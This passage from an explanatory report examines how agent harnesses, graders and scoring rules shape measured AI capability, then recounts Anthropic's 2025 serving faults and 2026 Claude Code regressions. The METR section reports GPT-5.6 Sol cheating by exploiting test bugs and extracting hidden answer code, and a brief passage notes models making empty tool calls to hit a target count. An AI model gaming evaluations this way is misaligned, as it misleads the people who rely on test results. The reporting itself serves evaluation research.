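In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) applied this decomposition to medical work. They ran five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, which made 8,025 runs in all. The tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and handling insurance cases in a browser. Because they repeated every combination, they could separate the interaction from the variation between runs. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and variation between runs for 18%.

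*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. On 100 programming tasks with three models and three harnesses, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. In the medical study, the same ratio was between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the kind of task. Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each team chose to compare. Zhang and colleagues picked three models close together on a public ranking, and three harnesses ranging from a bare minimum to one with error recovery and self-checking. Wang and colleagues used models that differed much more in strength. When they left out two of their five models, their ratio for the patient-history tasks rose from 0.64 to 1.45. There is no general figure for how much of an agent's performance comes from the model.

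Zhang and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one model's lead over the other can be very small. In the simplest harness, for example, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by 52.5% to 52.0%, a difference of one success in 200 runs.

On the calculation and patient-history tasks in the medical study by Wang and colleagues, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent delivered an answer at all. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 in eight of ten comparisons. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, and these runs look the same as wrong answers on a dashboard.

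Wang and colleagues then built their own harness and switched off one component at a time. Without a component that summarised older parts of the session, Qwen's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the accumulated text exceeded the model's input limit in 67 of 72 runs. A component's effect can also depend on the model. Without a planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's score on those tasks fell from 0.18 to zero, while Qwen's did not change.

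### Adapting the harness to the model

If a poor match with the harness can hide a model's ability, a better match should reveal it. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division tested this in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (2026), using a harness they had built. It had a common design with a few adjustments for each model family. GPT models received an editing command in a format that suited them. Grok did better with separate tools for viewing and editing files, and without line numbers, which it mistook for part of the text. Telling Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls encouraged them to check their assumptions, but the same instruction led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls until they reached the number.

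Gupta and colleagues compared their results with developers' published scores or, in some cases, with a benchmark's own records. Across 66 combinations of model and benchmark, the published score fell inside their 95% confidence interval in 44 cases, below it in 17 and above it in 5. A single adaptable harness can therefore recover nearly all of the performance developers report, which suggests that many disappointing results elsewhere come from the harness. However, the researchers were testing their own product, and matching a published score does not show that the model could do no better.

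They also found that removing limits on memory and time raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. A company that cuts its agent's time limit to save money could wrongly blame the model for the drop in success rate.

### When the scoring rule decides

Even with the same model and harness, changing the rule for counting successes can change the result enormously. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

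GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR uses the word for runs in which a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
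| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For a simpler example of how the rule has this effect, suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, solves it honestly 40 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the cheating runs are left out. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed each of those runs had it not cheated. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve. We can't know what it would have done, but if the testers caught every instance of cheating, its success rate without cheating must be between 40% and 70%.

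For GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding range is too wide to be useful, and METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Changing the prompt could therefore shift the measured horizon by many hours without changing the model's ability.

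### Faulty graders

A grader can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, which people reviewed before its release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark partly because models had increasingly been trained on its problems. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. According to Useful Machines' summary of the audit, 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description, and some tests rejected working solutions.

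That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct solution, no model could honestly score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Progress on the benchmark had slowed in the preceding months, which may have been because the test had little room left for higher scores rather than because models were reaching their limits.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder, many of the tests came from the original projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change. Such a test can reject a different solution that works equally well.

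The best score on the 731 public tasks had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks can therefore be passed, whether by luck, through weak tests or because the model already knew the expected answer. Gupta and colleagues found one way this could happen. The public test environments contained later versions of the projects' code, and this leak raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. Their own harness fell short of five published scores, four of them on this benchmark.

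An unchanged grader can still make a model's ability seem to change. If the grader wrongly rejects one style of answer, a new version of the model that adopts that style will seem to have lost ability. This happened with GPT-4 when it began to put formatting marks around its code.

### What justifies a verdict of "capability"

An investigator can say that a model lacks a capability when it fails repeatedly in several suitable harnesses, with a sound grader, working tools and an adequate budget. To say that a new version has lost the capability, the investigator must also show that the old version succeeds under comparable conditions, with the prompt and harness adapted to each version.

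One failure proves little about a model's ability. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Those 30 failures are enough to conclude that the model cannot do the task reliably, which is usually what the operator needs to know.

The investigator can check the grader by giving it solutions known to be right and others known to be wrong. Yao and colleagues ran a reference solution for each of their tasks and confirmed that it received full marks. This check is most important when the grader is itself a language model. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a model that reviewed finished customer-service cases rejected 16 of 92 correct results and failed to reject 54 of 137 incorrect ones.

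The traces should show that tool calls ran and returned something useful. When Wang and colleagues made their agent look up tools through a search function, Qwen found the tools but called them incorrectly, and the harness rejected calls in 95 of 96 calculation runs. The traces should also show whether runs ended because the agent had finished or because it had run out of time or input space. Refusals and fallbacks need separate counts, because a safety filter can lower a score without changing the model's ability.

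The number of harnesses matters because a single one may suit the model badly. Qwen3.8-27B scored below 35 on two of the seven harnesses in Harness-Bench and between 58 and 65 on the other five. An investigator who picked one harness at random would have had a 29% chance of seriously underestimating the model. The chance of picking only low-scoring harnesses falls to about 5% with two harnesses and to zero with three.

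It also helps to run a second model known to be good at the task. If the shop's refund agent keeps miscounting the days since purchase and another model handles the same orders correctly, the orders are solvable and the grader accepts correct answers. This doesn't prove that the harness suits the first model, as Qwen's results in Goose showed, so we should also check that the first model succeeds at other tasks of similar length in the same harness.

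### The harness nobody tried

Someone can always object that the model might succeed in a harness nobody has tried. Logically, no number of failures in existing harnesses can rule that out.

Without limits, however, the objection would make the idea of capability useless. A harness could contain the finished solution and have the model copy it out, and by that standard every model could do everything. Real harnesses can do some of this. Zhang, Xu and Chen gave customer-service agents a plan that someone had written in advance for each task, and compared the results with those from an equally long jumble of policy words. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Since the texts were the same length, the content of the plans probably made the difference. A success that depends on such a plan shows what the model can do with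 the plan writer's help. A fair test of capability should therefore exclude harnesses that contain information about how to solve the task being tested.

It is not always clear whether a tool or piece of advice gives the model part of the solution. A tool that the model uses to write its own plan contains none of it, but detailed advice for a whole class of tasks may contain much of it. In borderline cases, an investigator can repeat the experiment, replacing the advice with irrelevant text of the same length.

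The results of Harness-Bench also suggest that adding another ordinary harness would rarely raise a model's best score by much. For each of the ten models, the best of the seven harnesses beat the second best by only 0.3 to 2.7 points. These scores are averages over many tasks, so a new harness could still help a model succeed at a particular task it had failed, and a harness with a very different design might raise the average more.

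A verdict of "capability" is therefore always provisional, and it should list the harnesses tried, the time and memory limits, and the number of attempts. If the model later succeeds in a new harness that doesn't supply the solution, the verdict was wrong, and the operator can fix the agent without replacing the model.

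## Claude in August and September 2025: same model name, faulty serving

When GPT-4 seemed to get worse in 2023, researchers could compare two dated versions from OpenAI. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain of worse answers from models whose names had not changed. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three faults in the systems that ran the models. Almost everything known about the incident comes from Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

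A serving fault like this counts as a change of version, because the version includes the settings and the serving software as well as the model. Answers can get worse even when the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stay the same.

### Three explanations that fitted badly

In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, since some users are dissatisfied in any week. Two other obvious explanations were that Anthropic was deliberately serving worse answers to save money when its servers were busy, and that it had quietly replaced the model.

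These explanations predict different patterns. Under normal variation, complaints should not keep rising for weeks. Deliberate savings should make answers worse at busy hours. A replaced model should affect all its users from the same date. In fact, some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders have only its word for this. Users could easily have suspected the company of lowering quality to save resources, because one of the faults became much more common after Anthropic changed how it distributed requests across its servers. Ordinary outages may have added to the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying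 that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can take into account at once. Anthropic was preparing to offer a window of one million tokens and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent some ordinary short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to these servers, which answered them less well. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context configuration made the answers worse.

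At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September.

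The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if the wrong server answered one request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague using the same model had no trouble.

### Corrupted token probabilities

To write each token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. As a result, an optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the configuration back on 2 September.

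### The missing token

Before picking a token, the serving software discards the unlikely ones. It keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the model is completing the sentence "The customer asked for a" and gives "refund" a probability of 0.90, "return" 0.08 and "discount" 0.015. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps these three. If a fault then removes "refund", the software will pick "return" 84% of the time instead of 8%.

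In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, where the model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround, and in August 2025 they traced the problem to rounding. Claude computes probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, could make the chip run some steps with 32 bits. As a result, steps sometimes differed on which token was most probable. For example, the 16-bit format rounds 0.401 to about 0.4004. If one step sets a cut-off at 0.401 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most probable token is below the cut-off and gets dropped.

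The engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and, believing they had found the root cause, also removed the workaround. The rewrite went into service on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), and a different fault appeared, which the December workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and any errors were supposed to involve only the least probable ones. But with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the compiled code returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

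An investigator who restored the old code would have seen the answers recover and correctly concluded that the rewrite had caused the decline. But the defect was in an older operation, and the rewrite had only exposed it. Anthropic therefore replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

### From 0.8% of requests to 30% of users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share of requests misrouted was initially only 0.8%, but a user can send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent n requests would have a 1 − 0.992ⁿ chance of at least one fault, which is about 30% for 45 requests. An agent sends a new request at each step, so one long programming task can easily use 45. At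 the worst hour's rate of 16%, two requests would give a 29% chance.

Sticky routing keeps a conversation on one server, so routing errors are not independent. Suppose 100 users send 45 requests each, and 36 of the 4,500 requests, or 0.8%, go to the wrong servers. If the errors were independent, they would reach about 30 users, most of them only once. If each user instead has one conversation that stays on one server, fewer than one user in 100 is affected on average, but that user gets 45 poor answers. A user's chance of being affected therefore depends more on the number of separate conversations than on the number of requests. For 30% of users to be affected, many must have had several conversations or used Claude on days when the misrouting rate was higher.

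### Why the investigation took weeks

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. None of this revealed the decline users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent that writes a stray character may see the resulting error message, correct the line and still pass the test.

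Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate on affected tasks from 80% to 60%. If it affects 0.8% of tasks, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. An investigator would need about a million independent tasks before the change and another million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If it affects 16% of tasks, the overall rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 tasks before and 2,600 after are enough. The test tasks also have to pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

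User reports revealed the problem, but most were too vague to identify its cause. Users would be about equally likely to say "Claude has got worse" under any of the explanations. Thai characters in an English answer are much stronger evidence of a serving fault, because neither normal variation nor a cheaper model would often produce them. Anthropic also reversed the token-selection change on Claude Opus 3 because users reported problems that matched the fault. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine.

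Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The dates also overlapped:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; correction complete by 16 September |
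| Corrupted probabilities | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Corrupted probabilities | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| Missing top token | Opus 3 (suspected) | From 25 or 26 August to 12 September |
| Missing top token | Sonnet 4 (suspected, never reproduced) | From 25 or 26 August; rollback date not given |

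A poor answer from Sonnet 4 on 30 August could therefore have had any of three causes. Anthropic could not reproduce the missing-token fault on this model despite lengthy attempts, but reversed the change on it as a precaution. It is still unclear whether the fault ever affected Sonnet 4. An improvement after the reversal would not have shown that it had, because the company was repairing the other two faults in the same weeks.

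The best evidence about the missing token came from two small programs that reproduced the errors without a conversation or a whole model. One showed that a compiler setting that allowed extra precision caused the December problem. The other ran the approximate search for the most probable tokens, which gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. Since the code was the same, the fault had to lie in how the TPU system executed it. The fault was hard to isolate because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on. The programs proved that the faults existed, but not how many of the complaints those faults had caused.

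InfoQ also quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of one small piece of code) and objected that Anthropic's remedy was to rely even more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the approximate search, because a test could have compared its results with those of an exact search without judging the quality of Claude's answers. But the test would have needed to cover the batch sizes at which the fault appeared, and it would not have caught the misrouting.

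### Testing the served model from outside

Customers can't rule out a serving fault by checking the model name in the response. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined use versioned names, but none lets outsiders verify what is running under them. Responses also don't show which route a request took. But customers can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers statistically.

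*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of answers from a trusted source with a set from the service under test. If the two sources behave the same way, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set. Suppose a model answers a one-word question with "red" or "blue" equally often in July, but says "red" 90% of the time in August. Two July answers match 50% of the time, two August answers 82%, and one from each month 50%. The test statistic is the sum of the two within-month figures minus twice the between-month figure, or 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. Without a change it would be close to zero. To see how large a value chance alone could produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the statistic.

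For longer answers, the method counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included watermarking and quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision). Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Claude's weights are not public, so a customer would need saved answers from before the suspected change to compare with new ones.

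Some changes are too subtle for this approach. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models' text from the originals', and the classifiers did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests. For two of the paper's three models, none of the tests reliably detected the 8-bit version.

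Tracking token probabilities reveals much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages. In a trial on deliberately altered models, it had a 91.5% chance of giving a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic's service did not return them in March 2025, so Claude's users could not have relied on this method.

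*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, describes a later method that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to alternate between two words stays the same every time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the corresponding figure was about 90%. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

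*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests for each check. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software or quantisation at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, almost every check signalled a change, so customers could have learned very little from an alert.

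### Faults that affect only some requests

Most of these trials changed the model for every request, whereas Anthropic's routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests. At that rate, a tester would need about 373 independent requests to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one misrouted answer. At 16%, 18 would be enough. Sticky routing makes repeated requests in one conversation much less useful, so each request should start a new conversation.

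The tester must also recognise the faulty answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that asks a service for random numbers, because each model's choices are biased in a characteristic way. When another model answered 40% of requests, reliable detection typically took about 8 requests, and at 5% it took about 64. Extending this pattern to 0.8%, or 1 request in 125, gives about 400. That estimate applies when a single answer can reveal the substitute. If the models are closely related, the number of requests needed can grow with the square of the fault's rarity. A fault affecting 1 request in 125 would then take about 15,600 times as many requests to detect as one affecting every request. The misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4, which suggests that this harder case is the relevant one.

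A negative result therefore cannot prove that the service is sound. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives the same warning about tests of resellers that claim to offer well-known models. A positive result shows a difference, but not what caused it or whether the answers are worse. The provider may have changed the weights or the hardware, or may be deliberately rerouting some requests, for example for safety. The customer still has to check the answers on tasks with known correct results.

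A customer could also have compared two platforms. Amazon Bedrock offered Sonnet 4 too, but misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests, and neither the corrupted probabilities nor the missing-token fault affected it. If a customer's tasks, run with the same prompts and tools, had failed more often on Anthropic's own service than on Bedrock at the end of August, the serving system would have been the most likely cause. The comparison would have been most convincing if the customer had also run it in July, because two platforms can differ even when neither has a fault.

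## Claude Code in spring 2026: three product changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become less intelligent, forgot what it was doing and used up their subscription limits too fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. It reported that the API, through which programs send requests straight to the model, was unaffected, which was evidence against another serving fault like those of 2025. Of the three changes, one lowered a setting (version), one deleted part of the context (memory) and one added an instruction (prompt).

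### Less reasoning by default

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. The reasoning effort setting controls how much it writes. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more tokens.

In February, Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 was high. For some users, the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

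### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The API also stores recent input in processed form, in a prompt cache, which makes the next request much cheaper. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in a Hacker News discussion started by mfiguiere that the cache no longer holds a session that has been idle for more than an hour. If a user returned to such a session with 900,000 tokens in it, the API would have to process all of them again, which could use up a large share of the user's limit.

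Anthropic tried advising users to clear old conversations. It also tried removing old tool results, messages or reasoning from idle sessions, and removing the reasoning worked best. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, on the first request after a session had been idle for an hour, and then keep all new reasoning as before.

Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks the agent to tidy up some code. On the first turn, the agent works out that it must not rename a certain function because another program calls it. On the second turn, it reasons about the tests. By the third turn, it can still see its edits but not its reason for leaving the function alone, so it may rename the function. If the programmer sent a message while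 the agent was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and the agent lost even its reasoning about the current step. Users found that the agent seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug did not involve records stored between sessions.

The bug also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes explain why users reached their limits early. A prompt cache helps only with the unchanged beginning of the input, so each deletion forced the API to process part of the conversation again. At the Opus prices used in GitHub user benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it.

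The faster use of limits is good evidence for the deletion because the other two changes made the model write less, which should have slowed usage. It is also independent evidence, since a token count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. But there were other possible explanations. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes for two other cache faults, on 8 and 14 April. In a 12 April reply to cmaster11's *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (2026), Cherny blamed idle sessions with very long contexts and users who ran many agents or add-ons. He said that the team had ruled out other regressions in the harness, although it had fixed the deletion bug only two days earlier. Anthropic could settle the matter by checking whether the extra usage began in the same sessions as the forgetfulness, after the same idle hour, but it has not published such a check.

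### A limit on length

The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April after finding that it had harmed code quality.

### Which faults were active when

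Anthropic's report gives a single end date for the lower effort, but its release notes give different dates for different customers. The 4 March note applies to Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6. The changelog records that high effort was restored on 7 April for Team and Enterprise subscribers, and for people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Subscribers to the individual plans, Pro and Max, got it back only with the 22 April release, a change also listed in Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026).

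For users who stayed on Opus 4.6, kept the default effort and installed updates promptly, the active faults were therefore:

| Period in 2026 | Team subscribers | Max subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and deletion | Lower effort and deletion |
| 7 to 9 April | Deletion | Lower effort and deletion |
| 10 to 15 April | None | Lower effort |
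| 16 to 19 April | Length limit | Lower effort and length limit |
| 20 and 21 April | None | Lower effort |
| From 22 April | None | None |

The Team column matches the sequence in Anthropic's report. At least one fault affected Max subscribers continuously for seven weeks, so a Max user who was still complaining on 12 April could well have been right.

### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause predicts trouble in different sessions and has a different remedy:

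| Cause | Sessions affected | Models affected | What should remove the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | New and resumed, if the user kept the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Setting the effort to high |
| Repeated deletion | Only those that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Starting a new session |
| Length limit | New and resumed | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removing the line from the prompt |
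| Serving fault | Any, including direct API requests | Whichever the faulty servers run | Using servers without the fault |

In 2025, comparing Anthropic's own service with Amazon Bedrock would have helped expose the serving faults. In March 2026, the same comparison could have misled a customer who ran Claude Code on both, because the lower default effort applied to Bedrock users too. The customer would have had to bypass Claude Code and send the same tasks directly to the API at high effort.

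The staggered dates also allow a comparison between groups. Suppose that after 7 April the success rate rises from 75% to 77% for Team subscribers but stays at 74% for Max subscribers. Subtracting one change from the other gives 2 percentage points as the effect of restoring high effort. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the deletion, cancels out. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if something else changed for only one group in the same days, such as Team subscribers starting a harder kind of project.

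To assess the effect of the deletion, an investigator would naturally compare new sessions with resumed ones. Resumed sessions may involve longer and harder work, so the investigator has to check whether the gap between the two widened after 26 March.

In the resumed sessions of Team subscribers, the first four periods happen to cover every combination of lower effort and deletion. Suppose the success rates are 78% with lower effort alone, 65% with both, 66% with deletion alone and 80% with neither. Lower effort then reduces the success rate by 2 points without the deletion but by only 1 point with it, perhaps because there is less reasoning to lose. This difference is called an interaction, and an investigator might have too few tasks to measure it because deletion was in effect alone for only three days.

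### Why the average hid the pattern

Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that, for Team subscribers, lower effort reduces the success rate by 2 points on the 80% of tasks that use the default, the deletion reduces it by 15 points on the 10% of tasks in resumed sessions, and the length limit reduces it by 3 points on every task. If the effects simply add up, the average success rate is 1.6 points below normal from 4 March, 3.1 points below from 26 March and 1.5 points below from 7 April. It recovers on 10 April and drops by 3 points on 16 April. On a dashboard, this looks like one fault that gets worse, recovers in two steps and then returns.

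Averaging over all tasks also makes the deletion hard to detect, as it did with the misrouting in 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 1.5 points from a success rate of 80%, an investigator would need about 11,500 tasks before the change and as many after it. Among resumed sessions alone, the drop is 15 points, so about 135 tasks before the change and 135 after it would be enough. Collecting each set of 135 would take about 1,350 tasks of all kinds.

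The share of resumed sessions varies greatly between users. Anthropic described them as a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read the report. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recent ones. If half of a user's tasks are in resumed sessions, the deletion in the example lowers that user's average by 7.5 points. A colleague who starts a new session for every task sees no drop, so the two will disagree about whether Claude Code has got worse.

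### Why staff did not see the deletion

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few tests include such a long pause. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One, which ran only for staff, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tried the version customers used. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

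Failing to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence against it when the test conditions may hide the fault. Suppose the display change suppressed the bug in 90% of idle sessions at random. An engineer who tested ten idle sessions would have a 35% chance of never seeing the bug, and would need to test 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the suppression depended on the settings of the engineer's machine, no number of tests on that machine would reveal the bug.

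Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the public version. It does not say how many customers had the display change. If most customers had it, the deletion can explain complaints from only a minority of them.

Anthropic also reran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. With access to the other code it needed for context, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many future bugs the reviewer would catch.

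### What a 3% drop on one evaluation can support

Before releasing the length limit, Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation it ran more ablations, removing individual lines of the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. Scores on one evaluation dropped 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines or evaluations it tried, how many tasks each evaluation contained, or whether 3% means percentage points.

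The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they contained too few tasks or the wrong kind. Engineers would need about 2,900 independent tasks with each prompt, or fewer with a paired test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%.

Many evaluations, like many rates on a dashboard, will show some drops by chance. If there are 20, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop when the line has no effect, a given model has a 40% chance of at least one such drop. The chance that two models both show a drop on the same evaluation is only about 1.2%, so the agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is much better evidence than a drop in one of them. However, if the engineers tested 30 harmless lines, there is about a 31% chance that at least one would produce a matching pair of drops. The result is therefore stronger evidence if they already suspected the length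 limit before testing. They could have removed the doubt by testing only this line again on new tasks.

If the drop is real, the line harmed the kind of work in that evaluation. That doesn't show the line caused the complaints after 16 April, because the new model arrived on the same day. Anthropic (2026) describes a new effort level, "xhigh", which Claude Code applied by default when a user first switched to Opus 4.7. Someone who switched that day therefore got a new model, effort level and prompt at once. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 are a cleaner comparison. Removing the line immediately was still sensible, because the only benefit of keeping it was less text.

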